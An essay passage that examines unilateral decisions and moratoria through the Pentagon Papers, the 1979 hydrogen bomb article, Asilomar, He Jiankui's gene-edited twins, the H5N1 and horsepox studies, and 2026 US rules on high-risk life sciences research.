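People with access to government secrets seem more than cautious enough about leaking them. Ellsberg counts 39 years between his leak and the next on a similar scale, Chelsea Manning's in 2010. If everyone with a security clearance acted on a personal estimate of the public good, large leaks would be far more common. Fear is also a poor way to prevent unjustified leaks, because it stops timid people who have excellent evidence and may not stop a reckless person with poor evidence.

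### Widening the vote

The last reply is that Ellsberg should have imagined a vote among a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that many outsiders, including the American public, might have voted for the leak even though his fellow insiders would not have.

A poll from the time offers some support. Gallup (2021) republished a survey from 25–28 June 1971, in which 57% of American adults said they had heard of the *Times* articles. Of these, 58% thought the newspapers had done the right thing and about 30% the wrong thing. Gallup did not ask the others for their opinion, so those who said they approved made up about a third of all adults.

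*The Polls* (1971), an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, reports a survey by Harris, another polling firm, in which 70% agreed that newspapers should not publish such documents if there was any doubt about national security. But 58% also agreed that people should learn the truth about how the country got into the war, even from top secret documents, as long as these did not concern the current situation.

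The result of an imagined public vote would therefore have depended on whether the voters saw a danger. Ellsberg would have had to decide that for them, although the vote was supposed to check his judgment on that question. The real respondents also had the advantage of answering after two weeks of publication without an obvious disaster.

A better reason for including outsiders is that the insiders were judging themselves. In an interview reproduced by Famous Trials, Ellsberg told the broadcaster Walter Cronkite that executive branch officials could not be left to decide what the public needs to know about how well they do their jobs. So people whose conduct a secret protects should not have the final say on keeping it, and an actor can apply this rule before knowing how anyone would vote. The rule wouldn't help a scientist who had made a dangerous virus, because secrecy there mainly protects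 other people.

### Facts, values and self-interest

Some of the disagreement over the Pentagon Papers was about facts, as in the model. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, had not been allowed to see all of the papers. In 1989 he said he saw no "trace of a threat to the national security" in what the newspapers had published, so better information could have ended this part of the disagreement.

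How much harm the leak might do was also partly a question of fact. Elbridge Durbrow, a former ambassador to South Vietnam, argued in a 1971 television debate that it had done great damage. He said that four or five governments had formally protested and that foreign officials would be less willing to talk in confidence. He also thought that code names in the documents would help the enemy make sense of other intelligence, and that about ninety of the published documents bore on current negotiations or operations. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* concludes that the papers caused no significant security problem, although they could have, and had little or no effect on the rest of the war.

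That conclusion also counts against the leak's supporters. Ellsberg mainly wanted to change Vietnam policy, and there is little sign that publication did so directly. The larger effect came through Nixon's reaction. The unit that burgled the psychiatrist's office included men who later organised the break-in at the Democratic Party's Watergate headquarters, and the cover-up ended Nixon's presidency. Nobody could have predicted this in early 1971, so public approval of the outcome is only limited evidence that Ellsberg's judgment was better than his colleagues'.

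No amount of shared information would have settled other parts of the dispute. Ellsberg and his critics disagreed about whether an official's promise of secrecy still binds when the government is deceiving the public, and whether loyalty to the president is the same as loyalty to the country. Self-interest mattered too. McGovern had a campaign to protect, and Ellsberg said people will do almost anything to avoid being expelled from a group they value.

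The distinction affects how much weight others' silence deserves. If colleagues share an actor's aims and have studied the same evidence, their silence suggests that the actor is mistaken. It is much weaker evidence if they are protecting their careers or give loyalty more weight. Shared errors also weaken the evidence. Gelb recalled that most officials believed the rest of Asia would fall to communism if Vietnam did, and a majority vote among them would have reflected that belief.

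But the distinction is easy to abuse, because a person who wants to go ahead can always blame other people's objections on cowardice or bad values. It would be safer for an actor to make this claim only with outside evidence. Ellsberg had such evidence, because the study itself showed officials misleading the public. If the disagreement is about values, the group needs a fair way to settle it, as countries that want different temperatures do.

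### The hydrogen bomb article

Like Ellsberg, the staff of *The Progressive* appealed to democracy when they decided to publish the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Their case counts against the LessWrong writer's claim that altruists acting alone hardly matter where weapons are concerned.

The government went to court before the article appeared, and in March 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, ordered the magazine not to print it. The Supreme Court's 1971 ruling had left room for such an order in extreme cases, and Warren thought this was one. He thought a mistake that could help another country build the weapon would be much worse than one that temporarily restricted press freedom.

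His order could not stop anyone else from working out the same facts. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published its article in November. Newspapers had gotten around court orders in much the same way in 1971. Restraining one publisher does little good if another already has the material or can reconstruct it.

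Americans could not judge whether their presidents had misled them about Vietnam without seeing some of the evidence, but they could form a view on nuclear policy without learning how a hydrogen bomb works. Describing the problem without the mechanism would have made much of the same point at less risk, although the editors could answer that working out the secret and printing it was the best way to show how little the secrecy protected.

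The staff and the government disagreed about a question of value, how much public scrutiny was worth, and a question of fact, how much the article would help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. The government's weapons scientists knew more about the factual question, but they could not tell the editors which details were correct without revealing more of the secret. A wider vote might not have favoured publication, because it would have had to include people in the countries that a new hydrogen bomb might threaten.

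The article's effects are hard to trace. South Africa later gave up its nuclear weapons. India said it had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, though some outside experts doubt that the test fully worked, and Pakistan has not demonstrated one. There seems to be no public evidence that the article helped any of the three, though a government with a secret weapons programme would have no reason to reveal what it learned from a magazine. It is just as hard to show that the article gave the public more say over nuclear weapons.

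## Moratoria in genetics: recombinant DNA and heritable genome editing

A moratorium is an agreed halt to an activity for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Unlike the court orders against single newspapers and magazines, it is supposed to bind everyone who could act. One moratorium in genetics seems to have worked and another failed. In 1974 biologists agreed to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and there is no public record of anyone breaking the agreement. In December 2015 scientists meeting in Washington declared it irresponsible to edit the genes of embryos meant to become children, but less than three years later a researcher in China announced that he had done so.

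### The experiment Paul Berg put off

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was trying to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz wanted to copy the virus's genes inside *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, fearing that the bacteria could escape and spread a cancer-causing gene.

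Berg at first saw no real danger, although Mertz told him she would drop the project (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). He then asked other scientists for their opinions. By autumn he had decided to postpone putting the viral DNA into *E. coli* (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). None of the people he consulted could have stopped him, so his decision comes close to the deference that Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

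Berg's decision to give up his experiment bound only his own laboratory. In 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference that a bacterial enzyme could cut DNA so that pieces from different sources stuck together. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to combine plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Other researchers soon asked for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and Berg recalled being "really shocked".

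### The letter of July 1974

The scientists at Boyer's talk had voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. He met six colleagues in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. For a third type, joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, they asked only that nobody undertake it lightly.

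The letter set no end date for the halt, which was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. But the committee also called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a panel to write guidelines, so anyone who stopped work in July could expect a decision within about seven months. The committee admitted that it was reacting to dangers that were potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

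Eleven people signed the letter, and several were giving something up. The signers included Boyer and Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Berg had the leading experimenters on his side from the start, whereas Szilard had written to Paris in 1939 without Fermi's name. Berg also had the Academy's endorsement, which Fredrickson thinks made the letter look less like the impulse of a small American group.

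Europeans had some reason to see it that way. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Swiss biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague call the halt a "closed shop". On this view the Americans had the first interesting results and would probably go on exploring them while telling everyone else to wait. Berg responded by inviting Europeans to help organise the meeting, and Western European governments paid for some of their scientists to attend. Britain set up its own committee on the new techniques the day after the letter appeared in *Science*.

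Individual laboratories responded differently. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop the plasmid experiments he had under way. Ephraim Anderson, who studied gut infections in London, was annoyed because the version of the letter in *Nature* omitted a word. The halt covered two named types of experiment, but the omission made it seem to forbid research he had been doing for years.

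### Agreement at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 90 American scientists and 60 from twelve other countries attended. Berg chose the final list of participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. One of the four non-scientist participants recalls in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that their job was to explain how severely society would react if a dangerous organism escaped.

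David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They had trouble agreeing. Watson now wanted to end the halt without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed, and Maxine Singer, another organiser, demanded to know what had changed in six months. Andrew Lewis, a virologist, thought the animal-virus group's report was too lax and wrote a minority report on his own. He wanted such experiments to wait for safer carriers of the DNA.

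Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, offered a way forward in a session he led on what became known as biological containment. In addition to sealed rooms, researchers could use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some participants stayed up that night and designed a safer virus for carrying genes. The participants could now ask what precautions an experiment needed, rather than only whether to allow it.

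On the third evening a lawyer described how courts might hold researchers liable for accidents, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their work. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The organisers wrote a statement overnight.

The next morning Berg wanted to find a consensus informally, but Brenner forced a vote on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. Just before lunch Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement, and Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against, among them Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Under a unanimity rule any one of them could have blocked the agreement, but the majority vote let the work resume on terms that some of the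 field's most eminent members disliked.

The final *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of containment to four levels of estimated risk. Researchers could not eat or smoke in the laboratory at the lowest level, and at the highest they had to work behind air locks and shower on leaving. Some experiments still had to wait, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products. Participants expected to revise all these rules as they learned more.

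An NIH committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. In 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines, which were strict and banned some lines of research. The agency substantially relaxed them at the end of 1978, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

### How well the halt held

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists "universally observed" the moratorium despite widespread consternation. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* makes the same claim in nearly the same words. Neither source is independent, since Berg and Singer ran the Asilomar conference and the library is part of the NIH. The moratorium had no inspectors, so the claim rests on the absence of any reported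 breach. That is decent evidence in a small field where rivals watched one another closely, but it doesn't rule out secret work. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, says that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved in it.

The small size of the field was probably the biggest help to the recombinant DNA moratorium. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that a "very tiny number of people" did such work in 1975, and that cheap tools now make a repeat of Asilomar hard to imagine (Michigan Public, 2025). Scientists also had little to gain by cheating, since they couldn't get credit for a forbidden experiment without admitting to it.

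Shared funding probably mattered more after the Asilomar conference than before it. The NIH funded much of molecular biology in the United States and some of it in Europe, so it could make the conference's rules a condition of support, but it had not yet done so during the seven-month halt. Researchers may still have hesitated to offend the signatories, who were likely to review their grant applications.

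It also helped that a biologist who disliked the halt could wait a few months and then argue for lifting it, as Watson did. Breaking it would have invited legislation that might last much longer. Cobb thinks participants accepted their own rules because they feared harsher federal ones.

Compliance was weaker where these conditions were missing. Before 1974, Lewis had persuaded the NIH to share certain hybrid viruses only with laboratories that signed an agreement on their use, and Fredrickson notes that some researchers did not keep to it. Commercial interests also emerged. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt. The application broke no rule, but Berg worried that publicity about it would derail the safety discussion, and most participants at Asilomar didn't know about it. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. In the subsequent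 race to clone the insulin gene, according to Yi, researchers at Boyer's university broke the rules that had come out of Asilomar.

It is less clear that the halt prevented any harm. Berg and Singer conclude that the scientists who saw no risk were right, since millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. Europe's molecular biologists built a high-security laboratory in Heidelberg that the relaxed rules soon made obsolete. In the model's terms, the most optimistic actors had the best estimate. But nobody could show this in 1974, and it was worth waiting seven months to find out more before anyone put tumour-virus genes into gut bacteria.

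### Who was left out

Before the final vote, Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The group wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. The organisers had briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who belonged to the group, but did not invite him after one of them asked him about risks and he proposed talking about eugenics and who controls research.

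Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Berg and Singer later defended the choice by arguing that time was short and that such uses were still speculative. They had a point, since a meeting that tried to settle eugenics might not have agreed on containment. But the public did not separate the questions so clearly. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts that *The New York Times* reported in 1975 that the research had brought the alteration of human beings closer to reality.

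These complaints returned around the conference's fiftieth anniversary. Hurlbut's *Taking responsibility* (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than its rules. *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) summarises an editorial by the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy, who thinks the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take the concerns of the global public seriously. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) describes the 1975 scientists as performing responsibility by announcing their own restraint before anyone else could impose it.

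The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the scientists did not keep control for long. Towns, states and Congress took up the issue within a year or two. Local rules followed around Boston, and Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that they helped the biotechnology industry to operate there. Many biologists had feared that public involvement would stifle the research, but evidently it did not have to.

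Organizers of an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to include people the original meeting had left out. About 300 people from six continents attended, including critics of biotechnology and members of Indigenous groups, and they discussed topics from biological weapons to mirror bacteria. Cobb, who was there, reports that no single vote or statement was possible. Participants instead published 27 separate proposals, each of which needed the support of only a tenth of those present. The original meeting had reached a decision with a narrower group and a single question. Cobb also notes that participants again did not discuss human genetic engineering.

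### He Jiankui

In 1995, Berg and Singer reported that many scientists thought nobody should even consider making heritable changes to genes in sperm, eggs or embryos without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. Hardly anyone could have done so at the time. CRISPR, a cheap method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, changed that after 2012, and by 2015 Chinese researchers had used it on human embryos that could not develop into babies.

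That December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit on gene editing in Washington, with Baltimore chairing the organising committee. In its closing statement, the committee called it irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate, but it said laboratory research could go on. The committee did not call this a moratorium, and it named nobody to decide when the conditions had been met. In 2017 a committee of the American academies went further and listed the criteria under which it thought clinical trials might one day be acceptable.

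In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child was born later. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. He told a second summit, in Hong Kong, that he was proud of the work. He argued that millions of children were at risk from HIV and that a family like the twins' needed protection from the disease and its stigma.

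The medical case for He Jiankui's embryo editing was poor. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, which He's team also did, so the editing could at most protect the children from infection later in life. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and they seem to have varied among the embryos' cells. Losing CCR5, the gene He targeted, may also make some other infections more dangerous. Chinese investigators later found that He had forged the ethical approval.

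He Jiankui had not kept the project entirely secret, but none of those who knew raised a public alarm. Matthew Porteus, a gene-therapy researcher at Stanford, heard about the plan early in 2018 and told him not to go ahead. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, also knew. In April, He wrote to Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, that a pregnancy had begun. Mello replied that he disapproved, but he remained an adviser for months. Stanford later cleared its researchers of taking part.

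He Jiankui knew that others disagreed with him, since he had asked experienced colleagues and gone ahead despite their objections. Because they objected privately, he could ignore them without penalty. His motives were also mixed, since he had companies to promote and seems to have expected the kind of fame that in vitro fertilisation brought its inventors. If he sincerely believed he was helping, he is a good example of the optimist in the model, but better reasoning about the curse would probably not have stopped him.

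In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China had barred clinics from using genetically altered embryos for reproduction since 2003, but violators faced little threat of punishment. An amendment to the criminal law, in force from 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo.

### Calls for a longer halt

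In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander, Berg and 16 others from seven countries published a call in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making genetically modified children. They proposed that governments pledge voluntarily, rather than by treaty, to approve no heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it first gave public notice, discussed the plan with other countries for a time, judged the use medically and ethically justified, and found broad agreement among its own people.

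A fixed-term moratorium would have repaired the main weakness of the 2015 statement, because while it lasted there would have been no criteria that anyone could claim to have met. But each nation would still have made its own decision afterwards, so the most permissive government could have acted for everyone. Baltimore and some other scientists thought a moratorium too rigid. They preferred to set conditions and update them as the technique improved, much as the Asilomar participants had done with containment.

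No formal global moratorium followed. A third summit, in London in 2023, concluded that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body, called for a ten-year halt to heritable editing. Their members treat patients by editing cells that are not passed on to children, so they had commercial as well as ethical reasons to distinguish this work from heritable editing.

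Meanwhile, two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced research in 2025 on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. Both companies presented safety research as the first step. But investors who paid for that research will want a product, as Stanford's licensing office did in 1974, and they are unlikely to be the most cautious judges of when it is ready.

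Heritable genome modification is illegal in most countries, according to Cobb. In the United States, a clause in the annual spending laws prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of it. Congress first passed the clause in 2015 and has to renew it each year. South Africa's 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing research, which some scholars read as a step towards permission. However, the country's National Health Act appears to forbid the practice.

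### Why one halt held and the other failed

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Heritable editing, 2015–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act | A few specialised laboratories | Any competent CRISPR laboratory with access to a fertility clinic |
| What the rule covered | Two named types of experiment | Any clinical use, until it was safe and society agreed |
| Duration | Seven months, with a meeting planned | No end date |
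| Who could end it | The conference | Nobody in particular |
| Penalties | Disapproval, then loss of NIH funding | Different in each country, and unclear in China |

The number of people able to act explains a good deal. For example, if each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going ahead in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 1% with ten people and 39% with 500. A norm that nearly everybody respects may therefore be enough for a small field but not for a large one. By this reasoning, the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research required less restraint from each biologist than was needed from each embryo researcher in 2018.

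The risks also fell on different people. If recombinant bacteria had proved dangerous, laboratory staff would have been among the first to fall ill, so the biologists had a selfish reason to be careful. He Jiankui ran no such risk. The twins and their descendants, who could not consent beforehand, bear the consequences of his mistakes.

Penalties were weak in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said publicly that he also wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. He Jiankui's prison sentence may have discouraged others from trying, though a researcher who announces a plan and waits for permission is easier to stop than one who hides it.

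Even if a clearer rule had not changed He's mind, it could have changed what the people around him did. Porteus, Quake and Mello knew of his plan. A statement by colleagues had called such work irresponsible but left open when it would stop being so, and no international body was responsible for receiving warnings. If there had been a flat prohibition for a stated number of years, and an office to call, it would have been much harder for them to treat the plan as He's own decision.

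## Engineered flu and synthetic horsepox

Nobody was responsible for receiving warnings about He Jiankui's plan, but the United States did have an official adviser on dangerous biological research, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. When two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2011, however, the board saw their results only after the teams had written them up for journals. A few years later, a Canadian team funded by a drug company rebuilt horsepox, a virus no longer found in nature. The team consulted several offices, but none was responsible for deciding whether the method should become public.

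The engineered flu and synthetic horsepox studies are both dual-use research, meaning their results can be used for protection or deliberate harm. The flu papers led to fifteen years of changes to American rules, but almost none of those rules would have covered the horsepox work.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 rarely passes from one person to another, but it often kills the people it infects. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites a World Health Organization (WHO) count of 860 confirmed cases and 454 deaths since 2003. It gives the fatality rate as 58 per cent, but these figures work out at 53, and including mild infections that no laboratory confirmed would lower the rate further. The 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5 per cent, so a version of H5N1 that spread easily among people could be far worse.

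In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his lab had made H5N1 contagious among laboratory mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment. The US government had funded the work.

Supporters of the research mainly argued that it would improve surveillance. The changes that made Fouchier's virus contagious already occurred in wild strains, though not all in the same strain, so H5N1 might have been evolving naturally towards spreading among people. Health officials who knew which changes to look for could recognise a dangerous strain earlier. Opponents answered that the scientists were creating a risk, and that publishing the sequences would make it much easier for a malicious person to produce a damaging virus.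 Lewis and colleagues think this disagreement was never really resolved.

The advisory board recommended that the journals not publish the papers. Its members accepted that health agencies might need the findings, and *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) reports that the board tried and failed to design a way of sharing the details with experts only. Since 1985, American policy has left basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies it, and the government can classify biological research only in narrow circumstances without casting doubt on its compliance with the treaty against biological weapons. Unpublished findings also fall under export controls, so a scientist would have needed a licence even to discuss them with colleagues abroad, including the laboratories that track influenza with the WHO. The Dutch government tried to apply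 export controls of its own.

That left few options between printing everything and printing nothing. The board reconsidered the question and split, and both papers appeared in 2012. That year influenza researchers voluntarily halted such experiments while American and Dutch officials, the WHO and scientific societies met to discuss what to do. The researchers eventually lifted most of the halt, and funders began vetting proposals before paying for them.

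The 1974 halt on recombinant DNA came before anyone had put tumour-virus genes into bacteria. By 2012 the altered flu viruses already existed, and their makers had described them at a conference. A halt could delay the next experiment, but the board no longer had a free choice about the first two.

### The flu researchers' judgment and motives

In one version of the airborne HIV example of Bostrom and colleagues, a scientist reveals the discovery at a conference over his colleagues' objections. Fouchier's talk in Malta was similar, but he spoke before the officials who later objected were fully aware of the results, and no group had made a decision for him to defy.

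Fouchier and Kawaoka were well placed to judge whether the virus might spread and how surveillance could use the findings, but they had no special knowledge of who might misuse them. Security specialists were better placed to judge misuse but had no special knowledge of the virus. Pooling this knowledge would have been more useful than counting votes, and it should have happened before the experiments, when the answer could still have changed what the laboratories did.

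Career incentives may also have influenced the researchers. Lewis and colleagues point out that biology rewards people for sharing results, funders increasingly require it, and universities seldom grant tenure for papers a scientist decides not to publish. These incentives don't show that either man put ambition ahead of safety. Influenza researchers agreed to pause their work for a while, which people interested only in publishing first would have had little reason to do. But a profession that rewards publication will tend to keep people who believe in publishing, so an honest researcher who seeks a second opinion will mostly find colleagues who agree.

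The advisers' errors were probably not independent of the researchers' either. The board's members read the same manuscripts and discussed them together, and their belief that the work would help surveillance came from people who had cited it as a benefit. If that claim was exaggerated, the board overestimated the benefit when weighing it against the risks.

Because two laboratories reached the same conclusion at about the same time, one scientist's silence would have achieved little. Others may have chosen silence. Lewis and colleagues mention stories, which they don't document, of researchers who destroyed their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly dangerous result. If the stories are true, a scientist who uses the literature to judge what others would do will see only those who decided to publish, and so will underestimate how many people would disagree with publishing.

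Secrecy can also keep a group from correcting a member's mistake, because too few others can see the evidence. In 2013 a team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. The researchers got their journal's permission to keep the genetic sequence out of public databases until there was a treatment, which left few other groups able to work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories obtained the organism, their results contradicted the team's findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. The danger was smaller than it had looked, and restricting the evidence had delayed the discovery.

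### From a funding pause to a ban

American officials mostly used the control they already had over funding. The government paused funding for this kind of research from 2014 to 2017, then replaced the pause with a special review of proposals to create enhanced strains with pandemic potential. Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called the new review a step in the right direction in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018), but he complained that officials had not explained how much research the review covered, who carried it out, or how they reached their decisions.

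In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order suspending federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning work that gives a biological agent more dangerous properties. On 20 July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Agencies may no longer fund research that aims at any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if it could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, and recreating one that is extinct or eradicated. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who has campaigned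 for years against experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, welcomed the change and reads it as banning them in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*.

This policy covers all organisms and depends on a judgment of risk, whereas earlier dual-use rules covered listed organisms. Before applying for a grant, researchers must decide whether their project meets the definition and sign a statement of their answer. Their institution certifies the application, and the agency checks it. If the project might lead to one of the seven outcomes, it goes to a single independent review body. The agencies were to set up this body within 90 days, and it normally has 90 days to make a recommendation. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers answered no. A researcher who violates the policy can lose access to federal money for up to five years, and the violation can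 count against the whole institution.

The person most likely to think well of the project still judges it first. The policy allows for this by adding other judges and penalties for false answers, but most of those judges will see only what the applicant chose to describe. The audits therefore matter, although "up to" a quarter could mean very few.

Once a researcher has flagged a project, the opposite problem appears. The researcher's institution, the agency and the review body must all be satisfied, so the most pessimistic of them decides, as in the spoiler cases. Officials stopped 40 projects in 2025. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that they will stay paused and that about half concern tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and can be treated. An experiment that made it resistant to the remaining drugs could be dangerous enough to justify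 a veto, but it is hard to believe that all the tuberculosis projects were.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, because nobody could yet tell how officials would apply it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought it would discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar fears that the limits would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In August 2026 W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun* as necessary for fighting pandemics. Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused ordinary experiments with dangerous ones, and asked for a single example of the dangerous kind helping to produce a test, drug or vaccine.

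His question is fair, because supporters have used the promise of such benefits to justify the risk since 2011. But his list leaves out surveillance, which was the benefit the flu researchers claimed. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria. That would help with Lipsitch's complaint, but it would also bring back some of the weakness of lists, which cannot include experiments nobody has thought of yet.

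Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review panels. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the independent review body exist. In August, the NIH (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar with a biosafety policy covering all biological hazards.

### Rebuilding horsepox

Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but it is related to the smallpox virus. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus, and they need permission from a WHO advisory committee to study it. No other pathogen has such strict international controls.

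David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues made horsepox from DNA ordered by mail. It was the first published synthesis of a virus from the smallpox family. The American drug company Tonix paid for the work, and its chief executive, Seth Lederman, was one of the paper's three authors. He wanted horsepox because historical writings suggested that Edward Jenner's original smallpox vaccine came from it. The team hoped a horsepox vaccine would have fewer side effects than existing smallpox vaccines.

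Pandora Report (2024) lists three reasons the researchers gave for the project: to show that someone could make such a virus, to develop a virus that attacks cancer cells, and to find a possible smallpox vaccine. The first is the weakest, and Inglesby argues that scientists should not accept it because the same reasoning would justify creating any new pandemic risk to show that the risk exists.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), Evans described the experiment at a WHO meeting in November 2016, and Tonix issued a press release about it in March 2017. *Science* brought the story to a wide audience that July. Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

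### Who was consulted

The team sought and received approval from biosafety officers at the University of Alberta, and complied with Canada's national biosafety standard. DiEuliis and Gronvall add that the university's animal care reviewers considered the project, and that there were discussions with officials in the health ministry. The WHO committee that oversees smallpox research had no say, although Evans was a member of it. Its other members learned of the work when it was finished.

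Several of these offices could have stopped the project if the laboratory had been unsafe. But the main risk, as Inglesby points out, came from information that would make smallpox easier to recreate, while a biosafety office exists to protect laboratory workers and their neighbours. Horsepox was not a regulated pathogen, so it triggered no further review. Evans himself thought the authorities "may not have fully appreciated" that some steps might need regulation or approval.

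This made the approvals much less reassuring than their number suggests. Suppose four reviewers must each approve a step with V* = −1, and each judges as accurately as an actor in the model. If their errors are independent, all four will wrongly approve about once in 1,600 cases. If they all make the same error because they have the same description of the project and ask the same question about it, they will wrongly approve 16% of the time, as often as a single reviewer would. An applicant who suspects that the reviewers have missed the main issue also has good reason to give their consent less weight.

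The best alternative to synthesis was a natural horsepox sample held by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which later said it would have been willing to share it. Lederman told a reporter, in a story carried by KPBS (2018), that he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known about the sample. Evans had traced it in 2014. If both accounts are right, the partners had not shared what they knew even with each other.

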